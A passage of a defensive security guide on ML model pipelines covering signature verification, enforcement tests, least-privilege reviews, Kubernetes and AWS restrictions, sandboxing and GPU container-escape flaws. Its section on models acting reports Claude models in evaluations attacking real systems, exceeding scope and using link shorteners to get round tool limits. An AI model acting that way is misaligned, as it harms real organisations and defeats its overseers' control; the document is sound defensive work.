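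An exact match shows that the weights were quantised faithfully, but not that the original model was safe. Liu and Tsai note that an attacker can design full-precision weights to become harmful only after quantisation. In an Internet-Draft, Sharif proposes a wider scheme with signed records from the training data through quantisation to each output. It is an individual proposal, so an auditor shouldn't expect suppliers to follow it.

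The same gap appears when `convert.py` turns a public pickle checkpoint into safetensors. The intake job has to verify the publisher's signature before conversion, because the signature won't match the converted file.

### Who signs models and who checks

More tools exist for signing models than for enforcing signatures. NVIDIA signs the models in its NGC catalogue in the OMS format, according to Kliukovkin, but customers still have to set up signature verification when they serve one. IBM signs its Granite language models under the identity `granite.preview@ibm.com`, but calls the feature experimental and says breaking changes are possible. A team that accepts Granite models should put that exact identity in its policy and expect to update the policy if IBM changes the identity.

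Red Hat sells a supported version of the Sigstore tools. It made its command-line tool for signing and verifying models generally available in April 2026 (*RHSA-2026:8437*) and updated it in August (*RHSA-2026:50904*). However, the release notes for version 1.4 still list signing and verifying models as a Technology Preview, Red Hat's term for features offered for early testing. Customers who need support should ask Red Hat which description applies.

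Enforcement is less mature. Red Hat's Model Validation Operator adds a verification step to a pod and stops the pod from starting if verification fails. Red Hat's *RHSA 2026:50911* (2026) shows that the operator was still a Technology Preview on 5 August 2026, and the *Release Notes* for an earlier version advise against using such features in production.

The open-source project behind the operator has limits that an auditor should look for. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes an early version that checks a pod when Kubernetes creates it, but only if the pod carries a particular label. If a programmer forgets the label, the pod goes unchecked and no error appears. Admission control can prevent this by rejecting any pod that mounts the model volume without the label. The early version also allowed only one policy per namespace, so models with different signers needed separate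 namespaces.

The operator checks models on volumes that are already mounted. Kliukovkin points out that it does not cover KServe's download step, and therefore proposes a check inside KServe as well.

### Testing that the policy works

A policy file and a passing deployment don't show that anything enforces the policy. The team can find out with harmless changes to a copy of an approved model, in a test namespace with production settings:

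| Test | Expected result | Likely fault if the result differs |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy the approved model unchanged | It starts | The check refuses everything, so the other tests prove nothing |
| Remove the signature file | It doesn't start | The verifier skips unsigned models |
| Change one byte of the weights | It doesn't start | Nothing compares the digests |
| Change one character in `config.json` | It doesn't start | The signature covers only the weights |
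| Add an empty Python file | It doesn't start | The verifier ignores files that aren't in the manifest |
| Sign the same files under another identity | It doesn't start | The policy accepts any valid signature |
| Substitute an older release with its own signature | It doesn't start | The policy doesn't check the version |
| Substitute another model from the same signer | It doesn't start | The policy doesn't check the name |
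| Make the verifier crash, or block its access to trusted keys | It doesn't start | The check fails open |
| Deploy without the operator's label, or through a different launch script | It doesn't start | The check is optional |
| Try to change a file from inside the running server | The write fails | The model volume is writable |

For the one-byte test, this command edits a copy of the 148-byte safetensors file:

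```sh
printf '\000' | dd of=copy/model.safetensors bs=1 seek=147 conv=notrunc
```

Because the altered file is still valid safetensors, a refusal must come from the digest check and not from the loader.

If the policy pins the signature file's digest, the digest check alone will cause the refusal in several of these tests. To test the signer check, the team should temporarily put the new signature's digest in the test policy and leave the expected signer unchanged.

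The tester should also read the reason for each refusal, because a pod may fail to start due to a mistyped path or too little memory, which would look like a successful test. Kliukovkin fixed two timing faults that could have let KServe's own automated tests run before the platform had fully started. The team should repeat the tests after every upgrade to Kubernetes, KServe or the verifier, and keep the logs with the audit record.

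## Limiting what the loading process can reach

A malicious model can pass every check described so far, so reviewers also have to limit what the loading process can read, change and connect to.

In a rights review, the reviewer takes each pipeline stage in turn and lists the identity it runs under, the files it reads and writes, and its secrets, network destinations and devices. They then compare the rights the stage holds with the rights it has used, decide which it needs, and remove the rest.

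### What each stage needs

For the invented project, one target might be to give each stage its own identity, so that removing a right from one stage doesn't break another.

| Stage and identity | Reads | Writes | Secrets | Network | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Download, `fetch` | A reviewed list of model names | Intake folder | A read-only hub token, if a model requires one | Hugging Face, through a proxy | No |
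| Conversion, `convert` | One downloaded file | One output folder | None | None | No |
| Training, `train` | Training photos, approved models, its own checkpoints | Its own checkpoints | Short-lived storage credentials | Storage, and workers in the same job | Yes |
| Evaluation, `evaluate` | One candidate model, test photos without the answers | Predictions | None | None | Yes |
| Registry, `publish` | Candidates, scan results and scores | Approved models | Signing identity | Storage and the signing service | No |
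| Serving, `serve` | One approved model | Logs | None | Incoming requests only | Yes |

The download job can have internet access because it copies files without opening them. The conversion job opens unfamiliar files, so it has no network access and no secrets. The two jobs have to run in separate pods, because containers in one pod share a network connection and Kubernetes applies its network rules to the whole pod.

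The evaluation job should not have access to the correct answers, because code in a candidate model could use them to fake a perfect score. If the registry promoted models automatically based on their scores, a malicious checkpoint could be promoted this way. The evaluation job should save only its predictions, and a separate job that never loads the model should compare them with the answers.

### Comparing rights held with rights used

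Cloud logs show which permissions an identity has used, but AWS's CloudTrail doesn't record reads and writes of individual files in a bucket by default, so the team should turn that on before the observation period starts. `kubectl auth can-i --list --as=system:serviceaccount:ml:convert` lists what the conversion job may do inside the cluster. Running the job once with a trusted checkpoint under `strace -f -e trace=file,network` shows which files it opens and which addresses it contacts.

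The invented conversion job might produce this record:

| Right that `convert` holds | Used in 30 days? | Needed? | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole model bucket | Yes | One file per run | Mount that file and remove bucket access |
| Write to the model bucket | Yes | No, `publish` can do it | Remove |
| Delete from the model bucket | No | No | Remove |
| Connect to any internet address | Yes | No, `fetch` can do it | Remove |
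| Run as root | Yes | No | Run as user 10001 |
| Call the Kubernetes API | No | No | Stop mounting the token |
| Use a GPU | No | No | Remove |

Removing only the unused rights would take away three of the seven. The job would keep its write access and internet connection, the two rights an attacker would want most. So the reviewer also has to ask whether another job could do the work that needs them.

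Removing a permission that the job needs only occasionally is also a mistake. Thirty days of logs may miss a quarterly retraining run or recovery from a failed disk, so the stage's owner should review the proposed removals before anything changes.

### The invented pipeline before and after

The earlier ranking of findings listed the main thing each process could reach. Reading the permissions turns up more, as it usually does when the same few people write and run the whole pipeline.

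| Stage | What malicious code in a model could reach before | What it could reach after |
|---|---|---|
| Download | Nothing, unless the downloader opened the file; its account could write to every bucket | Nothing, unless the downloader has a flaw; then the intake folder and the proxy |
| Conversion | Every model in the bucket, with write access, and the internet | One input file and one output folder |
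| Training | All training photos, the internet, and other teams' jobs through a cluster token | Training photos, approved models, its own checkpoints, and workers in the same job |
| Evaluation | An engineer's laptop, with its saved tokens | One candidate model, the test photos and a predictions folder |
| Registry | Any published model, through an engineer's stolen token | Nothing directly, since only `publish` can write there and it never loads a model |
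| Serving | Cloud credentials that could read every bucket | One model, and the photos in the requests it handles |
| Customer uploads | Every customer's photos | The photos of the customer who uploaded the model |

Before the review, a stranger's checkpoint could reach the training job through `convert.py`. Malicious code in the checkpoint could then use the job's cluster token to start jobs in other teams' namespaces.

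After the review, the same code can damage only the file it is converting. Restricting the job's rights can't stop it from altering that model's weights.

Besides checking that the output is valid safetensors, the `publish` job should reject any links in the output folder, because a link could make the job upload one of its own secrets.

Each conversion should also run in a new pod. If one long-running process converts every model, code from a malicious file can alter every file converted after it.

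### What each control stops

| Control | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Non-root user | Changing system files, and many attacks on the host that need root | Reading anything that user can read |
| Read-only file system | Altering the program's own files | Changes in memory and in writable folders |
| No outbound network | Sending data out, fetching more code, attacking other services | Hiding data in an output file |
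| Short-lived credentials for one bucket | Access to other buckets, and use of a stolen credential after it expires | Anything the credential allows until then |
| Separate read and publish rights | Replacing an approved model | Submitting a bad candidate |
| System-call filter | Reaching rarely used parts of the Linux kernel, where a flaw could give control of the host | Flaws in the calls it permits |
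| gVisor or a virtual machine | Most attacks on the host's kernel | Misuse of the files, network and secrets inside the sandbox |
| Memory and time limits | Crashing or stalling other jobs | Crashing this one |

Most of these are a few lines in a Kubernetes pod definition. This is the relevant part for the conversion job, without the volume definitions:

```yaml
spec:
  automountServiceAccountToken: false
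  activeDeadlineSeconds: 600
  runtimeClassName: gvisor
  securityContext:
    runAsNonRoot: true
    runAsUser: 10001
    fsGroup: 10001
    seccompProfile: {type: RuntimeDefault}
  containers:
  - name: convert
    image: registry.example/convert@sha256:...
    securityContext:
      allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
      readOnlyRootFilesystem: true
      capabilities: {drop: ["ALL"]}
    resources:
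      limits: {cpu: "4", memory: 16Gi}
    volumeMounts:
    - {name: incoming, mountPath: /in, readOnly: true}
    - {name: outgoing, mountPath: /out}
    - {name: scratch, mountPath: /tmp}
```

Kubernetes gives every pod a token for the Kubernetes API unless the pod definition turns this off, although few machine-learning jobs use it. Many images also run as root by default, as LMCache's did. Python libraries often write to `/tmp` and may fail on a read-only file system, so the scratch volume gives them a place to write.

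`seccompProfile` turns on the container runtime's standard system-call filter. Without that line, Kubernetes applies no filter unless the administrator has changed the default. The filter can check which call a program makes and the call's simple numeric arguments, but it can't read a filename passed to the call, so it can block a whole class of operations but can't limit a job to one file.

Kubernetes can enforce several of these settings for a whole namespace through its "restricted" security standard, which rejects pods configured to run as root or with extra privileges. But the standard doesn't require a read-only file system or limit network access, so a malicious model loaded in a "restricted" namespace may still be able to send data anywhere.

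**Network rules.** This policy blocks all connections to and from every pod in the conversion namespace:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata: {name: no-network, namespace: ml-convert}
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes: [Ingress, Egress]
```

Kubernetes accepts this file without an error even if the cluster's network plugin doesn't enforce network policies, in which case the file has no effect. Policies are also additive, so this one can't block a connection that another policy in the namespace allows.

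Stages that need some network access are harder to restrict. Teams often allow DNS, the service that turns names into addresses, and block everything else. Malicious code can then leak small amounts of data in the names it looks up, so a stage with a fixed list of destinations should use a proxy that handles its lookups.

Allowing a job to reach a shared service lets it reach any account there, including an attacker's. The training job has to reach Amazon's storage service, but an attacker can rent a bucket there and put credentials for it in the malicious model. On AWS, an endpoint policy can limit the job's storage traffic to the company's own buckets. The download job's proxy has the same problem with Hugging Face, where an attacker could create a repository and have the malicious code upload files to it. Allowing only download requests through the proxy makes this harder.

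### Credentials

A long-lived cloud key in an environment variable is available to any code in the process. Cloud platforms can instead issue temporary credentials to a particular job. This AWS policy gives the training job the file access in the first table:

```json
{"Version": "2012-10-17", "Statement": [
  {"Effect": "Allow", "Action": "s3:GetObject", "Resource": [
    "arn:aws:s3:::shop-photos/train/*",
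    "arn:aws:s3:::shop-models/approved/*",
    "arn:aws:s3:::shop-training/checkpoints/*"]},
  {"Effect": "Allow", "Action": "s3:PutObject",
   "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::shop-training/checkpoints/*"}
]}
```

`PutObject` lets a job overwrite files as well as create them. That is acceptable for the job's own checkpoints, but the same permission on `shop-models/approved/` would let the job replace a production model.

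AWS can issue credentials that last only 15 minutes. A short lifetime limits what a thief can do elsewhere with a stolen credential, but it does little against malicious code still running inside the job, which can request a new credential as easily as the real program can. Restricting which files the credential can access therefore matters more than shortening its lifetime.

A pod can sometimes get credentials it was not meant to have from the cloud metadata service, a local address where programs can fetch the machine's own credentials. These may grant much more access than the job's credentials. Blocking outbound connections usually prevents this. For jobs that need a network, AWS administrators can require version 2 of the service and set its hop limit to 1, which keeps the credentials from ordinary containers but not from pods that use the host's network.

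If the model server downloads its own model, its pod needs credentials for the bucket that stores it. Delivering the model as a container image avoids this, because Kubernetes fetches the image before the server starts.

### Sandboxes and what they cost

Ordinary containers share the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw can let code in one container take over the machine and every other job on it. gVisor puts a second kernel, running in user space, between the container and the host's kernel. Kata Containers runs each pod in a small virtual machine with its own kernel.

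The overhead depends on what the job does. gVisor handles each system call itself, so a job that opens thousands of small files slows down much more than one that reads a large file and then calculates. A virtual machine increases every pod's start-up time and memory use. The team can measure the slowdown by running the same job ten times with and without the `runtimeClassName` line and comparing the median times.

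The sandbox belongs first on jobs that open outside files, which are usually short enough that the slowdown matters little. If it adds 30% to a one-minute conversion, a team that converts 20 models a day uses six more minutes of machine time daily. The same 30% would add about two days to a week-long training run. Training can run in an ordinary container if it loads only files that have already been converted and approved.

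### What GPUs complicate

To use an NVIDIA GPU, a container needs NVIDIA's device files and driver libraries from the host in addition to the kernel's ordinary interfaces. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit puts them in place with high privileges. Flaws in the toolkit or the driver can let code escape from a container that is otherwise well restricted.

Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* described a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, in July 2025. A malicious image could gain root on the host when its container started, because part of the toolkit ran on the host with settings taken from the image. The flaw, which had a CVSS score of 9.0, affected toolkit versions up to 1.17.7 and was fixed in 1.17.8. It also affected versions up to 25.3.1 of the GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit on clusters.

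The attacker has to supply the image, so a malicious checkpoint in a trusted image couldn't have used this flaw directly. In the invented pipeline, though, the checkpoint could have first started a pod from the attacker's image, because the training job's cluster token allowed it to start pods from any image. Removing the token and accepting only images from the team's own registry blocks that route. Wiz advises prioritising fixes for machines that run outside images, and notes that a machine can be at risk even if it doesn't face the internet.

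A second toolkit flaw, CVE-2026-24260, involves a gap between checking something and using it. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists versions up to 1.19.0 as affected and scores the flaw 8.5. The record mentions code execution and higher privileges but doesn't call the flaw a container escape, though the score assumes that the harm can spread beyond the toolkit. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260 NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2026) dates the report to 1 July. Red Hat offers no workaround, so the only remedy is version 1.19.1 or later. Running `nvidia-ctk --version` on each GPU machine will reveal an old version, but scanning the team's container images won't, because the toolkit is installed on the host.

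GPUBreach, an attack disclosed in April 2026, requires only the ability to run code on the GPU, which a malicious checkpoint in a GPU job would have. It uses Rowhammer, which reads memory in a pattern that flips bits in neighbouring cells. The attacker uses the flipped bits to take control of the GPU's memory, then exploits flaws in NVIDIA's driver to gain root on the host.

Many servers have an IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which parts of main memory each device can access. The IOMMU doesn't stop GPUBreach, according to BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer*. The Hacker News (2026) explains that the GPU writes only to the driver's own buffers, which the IOMMU has to permit. The researchers also used the attack to steal cryptographic keys from an NVIDIA library and to make models less accurate.

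The practical risk from GPUBreach is hard to judge. heise online's *GPUBreach* notes that Google paid the researchers $600, whereas a serious Chrome flaw can earn $43,000, and infers that Google doesn't consider the danger great. The article also reports that, of two related attacks, GDDRHammer doesn't reach root on the host and GeForge does so only with the IOMMU switched off. All three attacks target GDDR6 memory. NVIDIA's H100 and similar data-centre chips use a different type, so a team should check which memory its GPUs use before spending money on a defence.

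The simplest precaution is to run jobs that open unfamiliar files without GPU access. Scanning works on a CPU, as does conversion with `map_location="cpu"`.

Stronger sandboxes give less protection once a GPU is attached. gVisor passes GPU requests on to the host's driver, so sandboxed code can still reach flaws in that driver. With Kata, a virtual machine can have a whole GPU to itself and run its own copy of the driver. An attack on the driver should then give control of only the virtual machine, not the host, but no other job can use that GPU while it is assigned to the virtual machine. Wiz recommends at least one strong barrier, such as virtualisation, wherever different customers share machines.

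NVIDIA's time-slicing lets jobs take turns on a GPU but doesn't separate their memory. If the jobs belong to different customers, NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature is a better choice because it divides the GPU into parts with separate memory, though only some GPUs support it.

GPU jobs also tend to have settings that weaken a container's isolation. PyTorch's data loaders pass batches through shared memory, and a container's default allowance is often too small. Programmers commonly fix the resulting crash with `hostIPC: true`, which lets the container share memory with processes on the host. Mounting a memory-backed volume at `/dev/shm` fixes the crash without giving the container that access. Jobs that train across several machines may use `hostNetwork: true` for speed. Network policies usually don't apply to pods with this setting, so those machines need their own closed network.

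### When the model itself acts

Some evaluations let a language model run commands, browse websites or call other programs. The process can then do things nobody intended, even if the model file is harmless and every load is safe. The same rights review applies, but the reviewer asks what the model, as well as malicious code, could do with each right.

In four cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models were told in their prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

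Better information in the prompt might not have been enough. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked them, while acknowledging that real harm was more likely. The test environment has to block the connection whether or not the model treats the systems as real.

The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately turned on internet access in its own test of the same model. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer provides internet access as standard in its cyber tests.

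On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases, some on websites run by US government agencies. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its page-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

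Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic then switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, and will keep it off until it has confirmed that its new monitoring reliably catches such workarounds. Anthropic had given some of these tests internet access so that it could grade Claude on real-world tasks. The new tooling blocked every case in the report, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, so waiting for further evidence makes sense. The report doesn't give the number of runs Anthropic examined or how often Claude did these things, so we can't calculate a rate from it.

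An outbound proxy could have prevented much of this. A proxy that permits only listed sites would refuse a link shortener unless someone had listed it. If the proxy also refused requests that submit data, it would block most web forms, though it would have to decrypt the traffic to recognise those requests. Neither rule helps if a listed site has the software flaw, so tests of hacking ability shouldn't have any route to real sites.

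Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that before July the company had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside partners who run cyber tests on its unreleased models to:

- run them in a hardened sandbox with no internet by default, where the only outside connection is to the model's own API
- keep the API keys outside the sandbox, so the model can't read them
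- verify this configuration before every evaluation
- have the model try to escape under close supervision, without internet access, before the real runs begin
- confirm that the task can be solved, because a model that can't finish a task often looks for other ways to do it
- monitor each run as it happens, and stop it if the model leaves the permitted scope

Prompts should also state boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claiming there is no internet. If the claim is false, as it was in the four incidents, it gives the model a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Clear instructions are useful, but the reviewer shouldn't count them as a restriction.

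### Do tight rights slow research?

Researchers often object that tight access rights will slow them down, and the objection is reasonable. Someone who waits three days for access to a dataset may then copy it to a laptop to avoid waiting again, which leaves the data less protected than before.

The usual compromise is to put the strictest limits where outside files enter and give researchers a separate workspace with few restrictions and little to steal. There they can install packages through an internal mirror and run any code on public or sample data. The workspace has no production credentials, customer photos or permission to publish models. A researcher can try a new public checkpoint there first and use the conversion job only if the model looks promising.

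For access beyond that, the team can offer temporary rights that expire automatically. For example, an engineer requests the training photos for a day, a colleague approves within the hour, and the system removes access the next morning. If approval routinely takes longer than an hour, people will ask for permanent access and probably get it.

Leaving this work until later also makes it more disruptive. Anthropic started a company-wide security effort in April 2026. It reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights and customer data, and set its clusters to block outbound traffic by default. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features. After the July incidents, it also stopped some evaluations and delayed its riskier training environments for several weeks. A small team won't face disruption on that scale,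 and these changes covered far more than model loading. But a new pipeline can easily start with separate identities and blocked outbound traffic, before anyone depends on broader access.

### Testing that a restriction holds

A harmless script can try the things that malicious code would try. It should run in place of the real program, in a pod with otherwise identical settings:

```python
import os, socket
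from pathlib import Path

TOKEN = "/var/run/secrets/kubernetes.io/serviceaccount/token"

def attempt(name, action):
    try:
        action()
        print("REACHED", name)
    except Exception as error:
        print("refused", name, "-", error)

def connect(host, port):
    return lambda: socket.create_connection((host, port), 5).close()

attempt("internet by address", connect("1.1.1.1", 443))
attempt("internet by name", connect("example.com", 443))
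attempt("metadata service", connect("169.254.169.254", 80))
attempt("program folder", lambda: Path("/usr/probe").write_text("x"))
attempt("cluster token", lambda: Path(TOKEN).read_text())
print("user", os.getuid(), "variables", sorted(os.environ))
```

For the conversion job, every attempt should print `refused`, and the user ID should be 10001. The last line prints only the names of environment variables, so the log won't contain secret values, but a name such as `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY` shows that a secret is present.

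The script tries to reach the internet by numeric address as well as by name because blocking DNS alone stops only connections by name, and malicious code could still connect to an address. If the write to `/usr` fails with "Read-only file system", the read-only setting works. If the error is "Permission denied", the write failed because the user is not root, and the read-only setting may be missing.

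The tester should first run the script in an unrestricted pod, where the internet attempts should succeed. If they fail there, the cause may be a company firewall or an outage, and a failure in the restricted pod would not show that the pod's policy works.

The tester should test storage rights separately under each stage's identity. The training job should fail to read a test file outside its folders and fail to write one to `shop-models/approved/`. `serve` should fail to write anywhere in the bucket. For customer uploads, the tester creates two test customers and confirms that a process handling one customer's uploads can't open the other's photos.

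### Signs that someone has loosened a restriction

Restrictions usually weaken through small changes that fix some other problem. The team can run the probe every night in each stage's namespace and raise an alarm if an attempt that should fail prints `REACHED`. It can also search job definitions and cloud policies for changes such as:

- `privileged: true`, `hostNetwork`, `hostIPC` or a `hostPath` volume, which gives a pod access to the host's files
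- an outbound rule for `0.0.0.0/0`, which means every address
- a `*` in the actions or resources of a cloud policy
- a namespace whose security label has gone from "restricted" to "privileged"
- one identity that two stages now share
- temporary access that is still active after its expiry date

Reviewers should also check the log of refused connections. A sudden rise in refusals may come from malicious code or from a library update that tries to contact a new server. If the log used to have a few refusals each week but has had none for a month, the network plugin may have stopped enforcing the policy.
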